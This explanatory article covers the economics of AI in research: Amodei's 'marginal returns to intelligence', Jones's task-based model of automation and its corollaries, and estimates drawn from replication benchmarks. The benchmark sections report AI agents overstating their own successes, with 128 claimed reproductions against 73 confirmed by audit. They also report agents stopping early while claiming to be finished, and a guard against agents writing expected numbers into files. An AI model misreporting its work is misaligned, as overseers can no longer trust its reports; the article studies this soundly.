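# Marginal returns to intelligence: how better AI changes research output and the value of R&amp;D spending

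## Intelligence as an input to research

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra research progress that comes from slightly increasing the intelligence applied to a problem while holding other inputs fixed. A cleverer chemist may greatly help a team design a cancer drug, but may add almost nothing once the team is waiting for mice to grow. Economists are interested in this quantity because AI lets a laboratory buy something like intelligence by the hour, and the value of that purchase is far from obvious.

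Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, popularized the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wanted to know how quickly very capable AI could cure diseases and solve other hard problems. Benjamin Jones (2025) then built an economic model around the idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Both works use terms from the economics of production.

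### Inputs, output and returns

Research and development (R&D) turns inputs into progress. Economists usually divide these inputs into labour and capital. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek defined labour as workers and capital as everything else, including machines and factories. In a laboratory, the labour is the scientists and technicians, and the capital is equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges. Computers are also capital. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) classes them as durable goods that help produce other goods, including information. AI therefore counts as capital, even when its work resembles a scientist's. Research also takes time and consumes materials, such as reagents and electricity. If a cell culture needs a week to grow, adding staff won't make it grow faster.

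Output is harder to define. Jones starts with an outcome that people care about, such as how long patients with a certain heart condition live or how productive a factory is, and calls it Z. The output of research is the rate at which Z improves. If a chip's speed score rises from 100 to 110 in a year, the output is 10 points a year. If a laboratory closes, Z stays where it was but stops improving.

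If 100 researchers produced those 10 points, their average return is 0.1 points each. Suppose the laboratory then hires one more researcher and progress rises to 10.05 points. The marginal return is the progress added by that last hire, 0.05 points, which is half the average. It is lower because the first hires took the best problems and the newcomer repeats some of what colleagues are already doing. Anyone deciding whether to hire needs the marginal return, but the average is usually the figure available.

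Elasticity expresses the same relation as the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1%. Here 1% more staff brought 0.5% more progress, so the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity equals the marginal return divided by the average return. Because percentages have no units, economists can use elasticities to compare a chip laboratory with a cancer laboratory.

Inputs are complements when each raises the value of the other. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives examples closer to AI. Better software can run a production line very well, but the factory still needs robots, and somebody still has to perform the surgery after an accurate AI diagnosis.

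Complements cap progress but rarely stop it, and the cap can be surprisingly low. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* describes a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast car could only make the trip three times faster, because the hour inside the store remains.

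### The idea production function

An idea production function is a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of progress. In its simplest form it reads:

rate of progress = productivity × effort^ω × Z^φ

Productivity is a constant for the field, and if it doubles, so does progress. Effort, in the plainest version, is the number of researchers.

The exponent ω is the duplication parameter, and in this formula it is also the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. If ω equals 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, as if each scientist had ideas at a fixed rate. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses this idea to motivate counting researchers. If ω is below 1, researchers get in each other's way, and doubling their number less than doubles progress. The chip laboratory above has an ω of 0.5, so it would need 400 researchers, four times its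 staff, to double its progress.

The exponent φ, the difficulty parameter, determines how past progress affects later progress. If φ = 0, the same 100 researchers add 10 points every year, which is 10% growth when the chip scores 100 but only 5% when it scores 200. If φ is negative, the yearly gain shrinks as the easy improvements run out. If φ is positive, the gain rises because earlier discoveries help with later ones. For any φ below 1, research effort must grow (1 − φ)/ω times as fast as Z to keep Z growing at a steady percentage rate. With φ = 0 and ω = 0.5, 2% annual growth in Z requires research effort to grow 4% a year.

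*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same function and an estimate that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. The match with the example is not evidence for those two parameter values, since many other pairs would also fit. The paper also considers a formula in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Its reasoning is that a fast-growing workforce would first take the tasks that many people can do in parallel, leaving later researchers with work that is harder to divide.

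The choice of formula matters little for small changes but a great deal for the changes people imagine with AI. Going from 100 researchers to 100,000 multiplies progress by about 32 under the power law with ω = 0.5, but by only 2.5 under the logarithm. No historical record covers a jump of that size, so any forecast of one depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

### Amodei's question

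Neither formula has a separate term for researchers' intelligence. Amodei's essay considers that factor in a fairly extreme case, assuming the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". He defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

The later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the full definition of powerful AI and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. It can use everything a person working at a computer can use, including the internet, and it can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where necessary. Though it has no body, it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a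 computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

Amodei rejects two views of how fast such a country would make discoveries. The first is that the world would change within seconds or days, as superior intelligence improved itself and then solved everything else. He objects that somebody would still have to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because data and social factors already determine the pace of technology. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could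 direct work in the real world. This is more an appeal to the reader's judgement than an argument, and it leaves open how much of the speed-up would come from the group's intelligence and how much from its size.

Dario Amodei expects the effect of greater intelligence to be mixed and to vary by field. Just as economists ask which factor of production is in short supply, he proposes asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the passage the month it was published, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

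Other writers on AI had considered the question before Amodei. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what human evolution shows about the returns on better cognition. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* used the phrase "returns to intelligence" in discussing whether a self-improving AI would outrun its rivals. These writers were mostly interested in machines improving themselves, while Amodei focused on what research needs besides intelligence.

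### Five limiting factors, and how long they last

Amodei names five things that limit or complement intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world. Many biology experiments involve growing cells or waiting for a reaction, which can take days or weeks. Animal experiments take months, and human studies take years or decades.

He next discusses the need for data. In biology, he thinks quality is scarcer than quantity. The large protein datasets he once collected were noisy and often didn't show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from.

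Extra thinking helps least with the third factor, intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. The fourth factor is constraints from humans, such as laws, the bureaucracy of clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical laws, which are the only absolute limits of the five.

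His critics mostly accept that these limits exist but disagree with him about how long they will last. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* also identifies slow experiments and poor measurement tools as what holds biology back. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that intelligence needs instruments, institutions and real-world data to yield discoveries, and concludes that a cure will not come as quickly as he expects.

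Amodei separates the short run from the long run, because greater intelligence may help researchers get around a limit over a decade even if it is fixed this year. They might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. His best example is clinical trials. He argues that much of their slowness comes from drugs that barely work, because it takes a very large study to detect a benefit of a few months' survival. A drug with a large effect needs less testing and is approved faster. If he is right, better drug design shortens a delay that looks purely bureaucratic, though he still allows about a year for a drug to go from start to finish.

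*Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, published by the Brookings Institution, reaches a gloomier result from a similar starting point. In its model of an economy with complementary physical and intelligence sectors, the marginal returns to intelligence saturate. Kording says that returns level off if physical capacity is fixed. Capacity is nearly fixed over a year or two, but whether it stays fixed over twenty years depends on how much of the new intelligence goes into building laboratories, robots and instruments, and on how fast anyone can build them.

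Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first, then gradually less, though the limits never disappear completely. He doesn't estimate how quickly they will weaken. He also expects AI that builds smarter AI to matter less than people imagine, because the smarter system will face the same limits. This is in slight tension with his long-run argument, because if intelligence can find ways around the limits, more intelligence should find them sooner.

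### A smarter researcher, another researcher, another dollar

People discussing AI and research tend to conflate what a smarter researcher adds, what one more researcher adds, and what one more dollar adds.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the first two by treating the effective labour of AI researchers as their capability, raised to some power a, multiplied by their number. In the chip laboratory, where ω is 0.5, adding 1% more researchers of the same ability raises progress by 0.5%. Making the existing researchers 1% more capable raises it by 0.5% times a. If a is 1, the laboratory should be indifferent between the two. If a is 3, a small gain in ability is worth three times as much as the same percentage gain in numbers, and if a is 0.2, the laboratory would do better to hire. The paper calls the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest of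 its three terms to measure.

The return to an extra dollar also depends on prices. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, an extra million dollars pays for five, who add about 0.25 points to the chip's annual progress. The same million might add more if spent on test equipment, in which case the return to the dollar exceeds the return to hiring. The return to a dollar can also change when intelligence doesn't. If the price of running an AI system halves, a dollar buys twice as much of the same intelligence. A new system that does twice the work of the old one at three times the price is more capable but does a third less work per dollar.

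Amodei's "country of geniuses" mixes the quality of researchers (Nobel-level ability) with their number (millions of copies), and its definition leaves out the cost of the datacenter. He mixes quality and number again when he guesses that major biological discoveries could come ten times as often with "a lot more talented, creative researchers".

### Measuring something that has no unit

An elasticity measures the percentage change in output when an input rises by 1%. Researchers and dollars can be counted, so a 1% increase in either is well defined, but intelligence has no such unit. IQ tests rank people against each other, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Machine intelligence is even harder to measure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, researchers have yet to agree on the general concept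 they would be measuring, and AI systems have such different strengths from people that any comparison depends on which tasks and which people one picks.

Attempts to define intelligence directly have not settled the matter. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* records an exchange in which Yudkowsky wanted to measure a mind's output by how far it narrows down a space of possibilities, and the economist Robin Hanson objected. The blog Noahpinion reports that François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which leaves little room for improvement once the ball is nearly round. This limit would apply even with unlimited laboratories, so it is a separate claim from Amodei's.

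Economists can avoid defining intelligence by modeling how much a person or a machine produces at a given task and what it costs. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 images of cells for $10, while a technician sorts 200 for $100. The program sorts 100 images per dollar and the technician sorts two, so the program is fifty times as cost-effective at that task. Jones's model, which divides research into tasks shared between people and machines, can therefore treat an AI system in the same way as a microscope.

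Output per dollar works well as a measure for sorting images but badly for choosing which cells to study, and making that choice well may be most of what people mean by brilliance in a scientist. Jones acknowledges that describing creative search as one more task loses some of the insight. He also assumes that people can do every research task at some price. If a machine does something no human could do, there is no human output per dollar to compare with the machine's.

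## Research as tasks shared by people and machines

Jones treats a research project as a list of tasks. For example, an economist who wants to use confidential US Census data must think of a question, win approval for the project, learn the layout of the databases, write statistical code, test the findings and pass a disclosure review. A team designing a cancer drug must identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. The tasks can be broad or narrow, as long as the list covers everything the outcome Z requires.

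Economists had already used such lists to study automation in ordinary production. The closest earlier model is a 2024 one by Jones and Xiaojie Liu, in which machines can take over workers' tasks and also become far better at the tasks they already do. Jones applies both possibilities to research, where the machines include laboratory equipment as well as AI.

### Averaging the tasks

Let j be a task's position on the list, running from 0 to 1, and let r(j) be the output of that task. The idea production function becomes:

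rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Here ζ is the field's constant productivity term and φ is the difficulty parameter. The bracket replaces the number of researchers in the simpler formula. The integral adds up contributions along the list, and because the list has length 1, the total is also the average.

This kind of average, called a generalised mean, raises each output to the power θ, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/θ to return to the original scale. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays much closer to the small numbers. For example, if half the tasks have an output of 1 and half have an output of 4, the reciprocals are 1 and 0.25, their average is 0.625, and the reciprocal of that is 1.6, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. Multiplying the higher output by 100 raises the harmonic mean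 only to just under 2, while doubling the lower output raises it to 2.67.

θ is the bottleneck parameter, and Jones assumes that it is below zero. A task with no output at all then stops progress completely, whatever happens elsewhere. The same information can be written as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At θ = −1, his estimate for the median field, σ is one half.

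### When a machine gets the job

Output at each task depends on who performs it:

machine task: r(j) = m(j) × x(j)

human task: r(j) = H × l(j)

In task j, the quantity of machinery is x(j) and the quantity of labour is l(j). Machine productivity m(j) varies by task, while people have the same productivity H in every task. A unit of machinery costs μ and a unit of labour costs the wage w. Machines perform the first fraction γ of the list of tasks, so γ = 0.4 means they do 40% of them.

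A laboratory uses a machine only where it produces more per dollar than a person would. Jones writes the comparison as a ratio:

c(j) = [m(j)/μ] / [H/w]

The machine gets the task if c(j) is at least 1. For example, using invented prices, a programmer who needs two hours at $60 an hour to write a working data-analysis script costs $120. An AI system that charges $4 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $4/0.6, or $6.67, per working script. c(j) is then $120/$6.67, or 18, so the laboratory should use the AI system even though it fails four times in ten and the programmer never fails. This assumes that a failed script crashes visibly and costs nothing to discard.

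The rule makes γ depend on prices as well as ability. If each attempt cost $90, a working script would cost $150 and the programmer would keep the job. If the price then fell to $45, the script would cost $75 and the task would pass to the machine, even though the AI system had not improved. Jones notes that γ can be defined this way, as the share of tasks on which some machine clears the threshold, but for most of the paper he sets γ directly and works out the consequences.

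He then condenses all the separate machine productivities into one number:

M = [(1/γ) × ∫₀^γ m(j)^(θ/(1−θ)) dj]^((1−θ)/θ)

This is another generalised mean, with the exponent θ/(1 − θ) instead of θ. At θ = −1 the exponent is −1/2, so weak machines pull M down less than weak tasks pull down the rate of progress. The reason is that a laboratory can partly compensate for a poor machine by spending more on the task it does. Comparing M with human productivity, dollar for dollar, gives the cost advantage:

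C = (M/μ) / (H/w)

C cannot fall below 1, because the laboratory would hand any task on which machines were the worse bargain back to people.

### Dividing the budget

The laboratory has a research budget D, which it splits between X units of machinery and L units of labour:

D = μX + wL

The goal is the fastest progress the budget can buy. A unit of task j costs μ/m(j) if a machine does it and w/H if a person does. In the best allocation, spending on each task is proportional to its unit cost raised to the power b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). At θ = −1, b is 1/2, so a task with one-hundredth the unit cost of another receives a tenth as much money and produces ten times the output. Expensive tasks therefore take most of the budget but produce the least output.

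Substituting this allocation back into the idea production function gives Jones's Proposition 1. He states it as a growth rate, and multiplying by Z turns it into a rate of progress:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

The denominator is the price of one unit of research across all tasks. Progress is the budget divided by that price, scaled by the two terms for the field. Suppose machines do half the tasks at $1 per unit and people do the other half at $100. With b = 1/2, the bracket is half of 1 plus half of 10, or 5.5, and squaring it gives a price of $30.25, compared with $100 if people did every task.

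The machine spending share, s, follows from the same allocation:

s = 1 / [1 + ((1 − γ)/γ) × C^b]

In the example, C is 100, so s is 1/11, and machines do half the work for about 9% of the money. The spending share s equals γ only when machines are no better value than people (C = 1), and it falls as machines improve. A laboratory that spends little on machines may therefore have automated either very little or a great deal at low cost.

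Published statistics are not enough to distinguish these two cases. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD figures, so Jones often sets s at one-third, though he warns that much of the remainder pays for buildings and materials. In several examples he pairs this with γ = 1/2. At θ = −1, these values give C = 4. With γ = 0.8, C would be 64, and with γ = 0.4 it would be about 1.8. The spending share is the easiest of these quantities to look up, but someone still has to count the tasks.

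### Twice as fast, or four times

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) illustrated how strong bottlenecks can be. He imagined a cancer research programme with a productivity of 1 at every task, then made half the tasks instantaneous, perfect and free. Progress would only double, because the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2.

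That figure holds if the people and money on the other half of the tasks stay the same. The model in his paper allows the budget to move, which raises the figure to 4. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on ten equal tasks, $100,000 each, and five of them become free. If the other five keep their $100,000, each still produces 1, and the harmonic mean across all ten is 2. But if the laboratory spreads the $500,000 it has saved across the five remaining tasks, their funding and output double, and the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4.

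The same result follows from Corollary 3 of the paper, which covers any improvement in machines. Call the bracket in the price formula J:

J = γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b

The machine term makes up a fraction s of J, exactly the machine spending share. Now multiply machine productivity by λ. The machine term shrinks to λ^(−b) of its old size and the human term does not change, so J becomes J × (1 − s + sλ^(−b)). Progress varies with J^(−1/b), and therefore rises by the factor:

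(1 − s + sλ^(−b))^(−1/b)

If the machine tasks become free, λ is infinite and λ^(−b) is zero, so the factor reduces to (1 − s)^(−1/b). In the ten-task laboratory, the half of the tasks that became free had accounted for half the spending, so s is 1/2. With b = 1/2, the factor is (1/2)^(−2), or 4.

The figure that applies depends on what the leftover money can buy. A group whose remaining work is interviewing patients could hire more interviewers and get close to 4. A group waiting for one long animal study to finish would stay near 2, at least until it found a different way to run the study.

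### What the model takes for granted

The fourfold gain assumes, among other things, that wages and machine prices stay fixed. Jones holds them fixed because R&D is only around 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory in a field tried to move its savings into the same few specialist jobs, the specialists' wages would rise, and a laboratory that doubled its spending on them would get less than twice the work.

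The model also assumes that output at every task grows in proportion to spending on it, with no crowding among researchers and no waiting. Doubling the whole budget therefore doubles the rate of progress, as if the duplication parameter ω were 1, and the marginal return to a research dollar equals the average return.

People in the model can do every task, and they do all of them equally well. Letting human productivity vary would only require a second index alongside M, but it would change which tasks are most worth automating. With equal productivity, a laboratory gains the same amount whichever task it automates next, provided the machines are equally good at every task. A real laboratory would gain most by automating the tasks that people do slowly.

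The list of tasks is also fixed, which seems the hardest assumption to defend. Jones cites economist Bronwyn Hall's commentary on his paper, which discusses particle physics. Computers transformed key tasks in that field, yet people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people. If automating one task adds another to the human list, γ rises by less than the number of automated tasks would suggest.

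### Reading γ and C off a benchmark

Jones proposes estimating these quantities from benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which AI developers compare their systems. Researchers would first choose a research outcome and list all the tasks behind it. For each task, they would measure correct results per dollar for an AI system and for a person, which gives c(j). The share of tasks where c(j) is at least 1 is γ, counting only AI among the machines. They would then estimate θ by experimentally varying the effort on different tasks.

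C is the generalised mean of the c(j) values on the machine tasks, and the choice of mean makes a large difference. Suppose an AI system is a hundred times as cost-effective as a person on nine tasks and only matches a person on the tenth. The ordinary average of the ten ratios is about 90, but with θ = −1 the correct average is about 28, because the laboratory must spend much of its machine budget on the tenth task.

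His main example of a suitable benchmark is *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI. It tests whether AI agents can replicate the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference from scratch. An agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and browse the web over many steps. Each agent received the paper, some clarifications from its authors and a computer with one graphics processor (GPU), but could not look at the authors' code.

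To mark the attempts, the researchers worked with an author of each paper to break its replication into a tree of requirements. The trees end in 8,316 items, which a second language model marked as pass or fail. Some items test whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results matched the paper. Each branch's score is the average of the branches below it, weighted by importance, so an agent can earn credit for correct code that never produced a result.

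Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored below 10%. Jones describes the top score as an AI system replicating 21% of the research tasks, and suggests that the tasks an AI can do reliably and more cheaply would make up γ.

The 21% is an average of weighted scores over 20 papers, not a share of tasks. *CLEAR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also describes the score as a weighted mean. Each paper counts equally in the average, but one paper's tree has 94 items and another's has 2,551, so an item in the short tree has, on average, 27 times the weight of an item in the long one. A laboratory could hand over a fifth of the work only if the agent passed the same fifth of the items every time, and the average does not distinguish this from passing each item one time in five.

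The scores also depend on how the researchers set up the agents. Most models tended to stop early, saying that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted the agents to work piece by piece, o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, above the headline 21%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. On a reduced version of the test that marked only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. A γ estimated from any one of these scores would partly reflect the prompts and the choice of items.

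The human results also make it difficult to treat a score as a task share. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. If scores were task shares, trained people could do only 41% of the tasks, but in the model people can do all of them. Even the original authors' code would probably not score 100%, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

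These figures allow a rough comparison of cost-effectiveness. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, 48 hours of human work costs $2,880 and buys about 1.4 percentage points per $100. The study estimated that a 12-hour run of o1 cost $400, so its longest run, at 36 hours, would cost about $1,200. That buys about 2.2 points per $100, which makes c roughly 1.5 in the machine's favour. A shorter period would favour the machine more, because o1 did most of its useful work in the first hour and then levelled off, while the people started slowly and overtook it after about a day. In the model, doubling a machine's time doubles its output, but here most of the extra hours added almost nothing.

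Points per dollar is the wrong measure if the goal is a fully replicated paper. Several attempts that each earn a quarter of the points do not add up to one complete replication, particularly if they all succeed on the same parts of the paper.

### Replication tests in 2026

Scores on the full PaperBench have risen since 2025, though less than one might expect given how much the underlying models have improved. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents AiScientist, a system that organises an AI agent's work over a long project. It averaged 30.5% with one underlying model and 33.7% with another, about 10 and 11 points above the strongest comparison agent using the same model. Some of the rise from 21% may come from differences in how each study marked the attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Evaluating all 20 papers once cost about $832,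 which, according to the paper, limits how often the test can be repeated.

A newer benchmark comes closer to what the model needs, because it counts complete results. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, selected 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper they fixed one central number in advance, such as a classification accuracy of 79.42%, together with a tolerance and a budget of computing time. The agent passed only if it obtained that number from an experiment it had run itself. The researchers also sorted the papers by what the authors had released, and the best pass rate in each group fell as the agent had more to rebuild:

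| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Rebuild the method from the paper | 15% |

These results don't show the limits of current AI, because Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt at each paper and tested four cheaper models, mostly with freely available weights, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The comparison between the groups is more informative than the levels, because it shows that the share of work an AI system can take over depends on what other people have supplied. A laboratory could raise its γ by keeping tidier code. The strongest recent models have almost no room left to improve on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark where agents only rerun released code that is known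 to work.

On papers that required training a model, the agent with the highest average score obtained at least a partial result in 22 of 33 attempts but reproduced the central number in only 9. A laboratory that needs part of an experiment would therefore have a γ of about two-thirds, while one that needs the central number would have a γ of about a quarter.

Lack of computing time does not explain the shortfall. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their allowance on average, and agents used only 6.2% on the papers with the largest allowances, which the researchers suspect were harder. The unused machine capital x(j) is another sign that output does not rise in proportion to the input, contrary to the model's assumption.

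Similar tests now exist well beyond machine learning. *NatureBench* (2026) lists benchmarks that draw on papers in social science, medicine and astrophysics, and some built around software for materials science and the Large Hadron Collider. In principle, researchers could use these to estimate γ and C for each field. But most of them test whether an agent can recover or assess a published finding, so a person has already chosen a question that turned out to have an answer. An estimate from replication will probably be too high for original research, where choosing the question is one of the tasks.

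A trial reported by R&D World shows how much that omission can matter. AI agents with budgets of $3,000 spent six days on research projects. They capably reviewed literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, and would have scored well on a checklist of those steps. But they also kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and the reviewers rejected the papers.

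### One wrong answer, and the cost of checking

Jones points out that a research project often needs every part to work. The 2% that an AI system gets wrong may therefore ruin the whole project, just as a rocket without its engine will not fly, however good its other parts are. A score of 98% is excellent in a mathematics exam because marks add up, and a wrong answer to one question does not spoil the others. But if a project has 50 steps and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, all 50 will be right only 36% of the time.

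The result is even harsher under the generalised mean with θ = −1, where zero output on 2% of the tasks makes the total zero while the exam average remains at 98%. This overstates the danger when the system's weaknesses are known, because a sensible laboratory would assign those tasks to people. The system would then be almost as useful as one would expect from its score. But if nobody knows in advance where the errors will fall, someone has to check all the work.

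The laboratory must therefore add checking to its list of tasks. Jones mentions this in a footnote and expects people and AI systems to share the job. Checking can easily cost more than the work being checked. The AI system in the earlier example writes scripts for $4 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. If its bad scripts run smoothly but produce wrong numbers, and a programmer on $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to inspect each script, an attempt costs $24 and a working script costs $40. The AI system's cost advantage over the programmer falls from a factor of 18 to a factor of 3. If inspection takes an hour, a working script costs about $107 and the advantage almost disappears. At 70 minutes, it would be cheaper to have the programmer write the script.

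Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for inspection, because a laboratory that relies on them can accept false results and discard good ones. In the trials by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but an independent audit confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when the audit confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

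The same trials show how much checking can add to the cost of AI work. The agents' runs cost $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction once the failures are included. These figures cover the models and computing time but not the audit. If a person paid the hypothetical wage of $60 an hour had spent one hour inspecting each of the 396 runs, the cost per confirmed reproduction would have been about $390. Suppose a researcher at the same wage could do the same reproduction in three working days, for $1,440. That would be about 22 times the AI system's cost without the inspection and less than 4 times its cost with it.

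Cheaper checking would therefore raise C, and would also raise γ for tasks that people still do only because of the cost of inspection. Starace and colleagues estimated that marking one replication attempt takes an expert tens of hours, while their automated judge did it for about $66. They also reran each submission on a clean computer, so that an agent could not pass by writing the expected number into a file. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model trace every reported figure back to the run that produced it. Its ratings of which results had been reproduced agreed with those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare agents over hundreds of runs, but a laboratory relying on a single result would still want a person to check it.

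Agents can also do some of the checking while they work. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) argues that an agent's final message is not enough evidence of a replication. Its procedure requires the agent to keep a permanent record of each target and run set checks before marking a target as matched. All 12 runs met the procedure's conditions for completion, but they covered only four papers, too few to show how widely it would work. The RECLAIM runs suggest that such checks matter. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to rebuild a method without comparing any part of it with the numbers in the paper. In the successful attempts, agents that had to rebuild something usually tested it against a published figure before running the full experiment.

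## What smarter machines add, and what wider automation adds

Better AI can speed up research in two ways. A system that analyses microscope images in half the time raises machine productivity, M, while one that takes over image analysis from technicians raises the task share, γ. Jones works out the effect of each change, and then of both together, in Corollaries 2 to 6 of his paper.

One laboratory can serve for all five results. Its bottleneck parameter θ is −1, and it spends a third of its budget on machines, which do half the tasks. As before, these figures give machines a fourfold cost advantage (C = 4). If a unit of a machine task costs $1, a unit of a human task costs $4, and the price of one unit of research is:

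(½ × √1 + ½ × √4)² = 1.5² = $2.25

The budget stays the same throughout, so halving this price doubles the rate of progress.

### Better machines at the same tasks

For small improvements, Corollary 2 shows that a 1% rise in M raises progress by s%, where s is the machine spending share. The laboratory spends a third of its money on machines, so machines that are 1% better raise progress by a third of 1%. This elasticity is the model's version of the marginal return to intelligence. It cannot exceed 1 because a laboratory cannot spend more than its whole budget on machines.

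Progress varies with J^(−1/b), and the machine term makes up a fraction s of J. When M rises by 1%, the machine term shrinks by b%, J shrinks by s × b%, and progress rises by s × b/b, or s%. The b cancels, so θ doesn't matter for a small improvement once s is known. Slightly better machines therefore help two fields with equal machine spending equally, even if bottlenecks are severe in one and mild in the other.

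θ matters a great deal for large improvements, which Corollary 3 covers. As machines improve, the laboratory needs less money to get what it wants from them, so s falls, and the elasticity falls with it.

| Machine productivity multiplied by (λ) | Price of a unit of research | Progress multiplied by | Machine spending share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.25 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | $1.83 | 1.23 | 26% |
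| 10 | $1.34 | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 | $1.10 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Unlimited | $1.00 | 2.25 | 0% |

If the elasticity stayed at a third, machines a hundred times better would multiply progress by 4.6, more than double the correct figure. The first tenfold improvement provides most of the possible gain. The second adds about half as much as the first, and all further improvement, up to perfect and free machines, adds less still. Improving the existing machines can multiply progress by at most 2.25, because it doesn't reduce the cost of the human tasks. With milder bottlenecks (θ = −½) and the same spending share, that ceiling would be about 3.4.

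Computers are a real example of a very large λ. Jones estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while the economy's average productivity has only roughly tripled. This comparison covers wider automation as well as better machines, because computers also spread to a huge number of new tasks over that period. But it concerns the whole economy, and research could respond differently.

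### AI is only part of the machinery

The table assumes that every machine in the laboratory improves at once, including the centrifuges. But much of the spending outside labour pays for things that better AI would leave as they are. Corollary 4 therefore lets AI do only a fraction ν of the machine tasks. If AI and the other machines start out equally productive, the most that unlimited AI can do is multiply progress by:

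(1 − νs)^(−1/b)

With ν = ½ and s = ⅓, this is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44. AI that is ten times better gives 1.27, and AI a hundred times better gives 1.38. The other machines limit the average productivity of all the machines, just as people limit the productivity of the whole laboratory, so even unlimited AI raises the machines' average only fourfold.

The product νs is AI's share of the total research budget, here one-sixth. When that share is small and θ is −1, the greatest possible gain is about twice the share. A laboratory that spends 2% of its budget on AI would gain at most about 4% from a perfect, free version of its current systems if it kept using them for the same jobs. A large gain would require giving AI new jobs.

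### The same machines at more tasks

Corollary 5 keeps M fixed and lets machines take over tasks from people. Let ρ be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. Progress is then multiplied by:

(ρ + (1 − ρ) × s/γ)^(−1/b)

If machines take over half of the human tasks, the laboratory gets 1.44 times as much research from the same budget. If they take over 90%, it gets 2.04 times as much. Full automation (ρ = 0) gives 2.25 times as much, because a unit of research that used to cost $2.25 now costs $1, the machine price.

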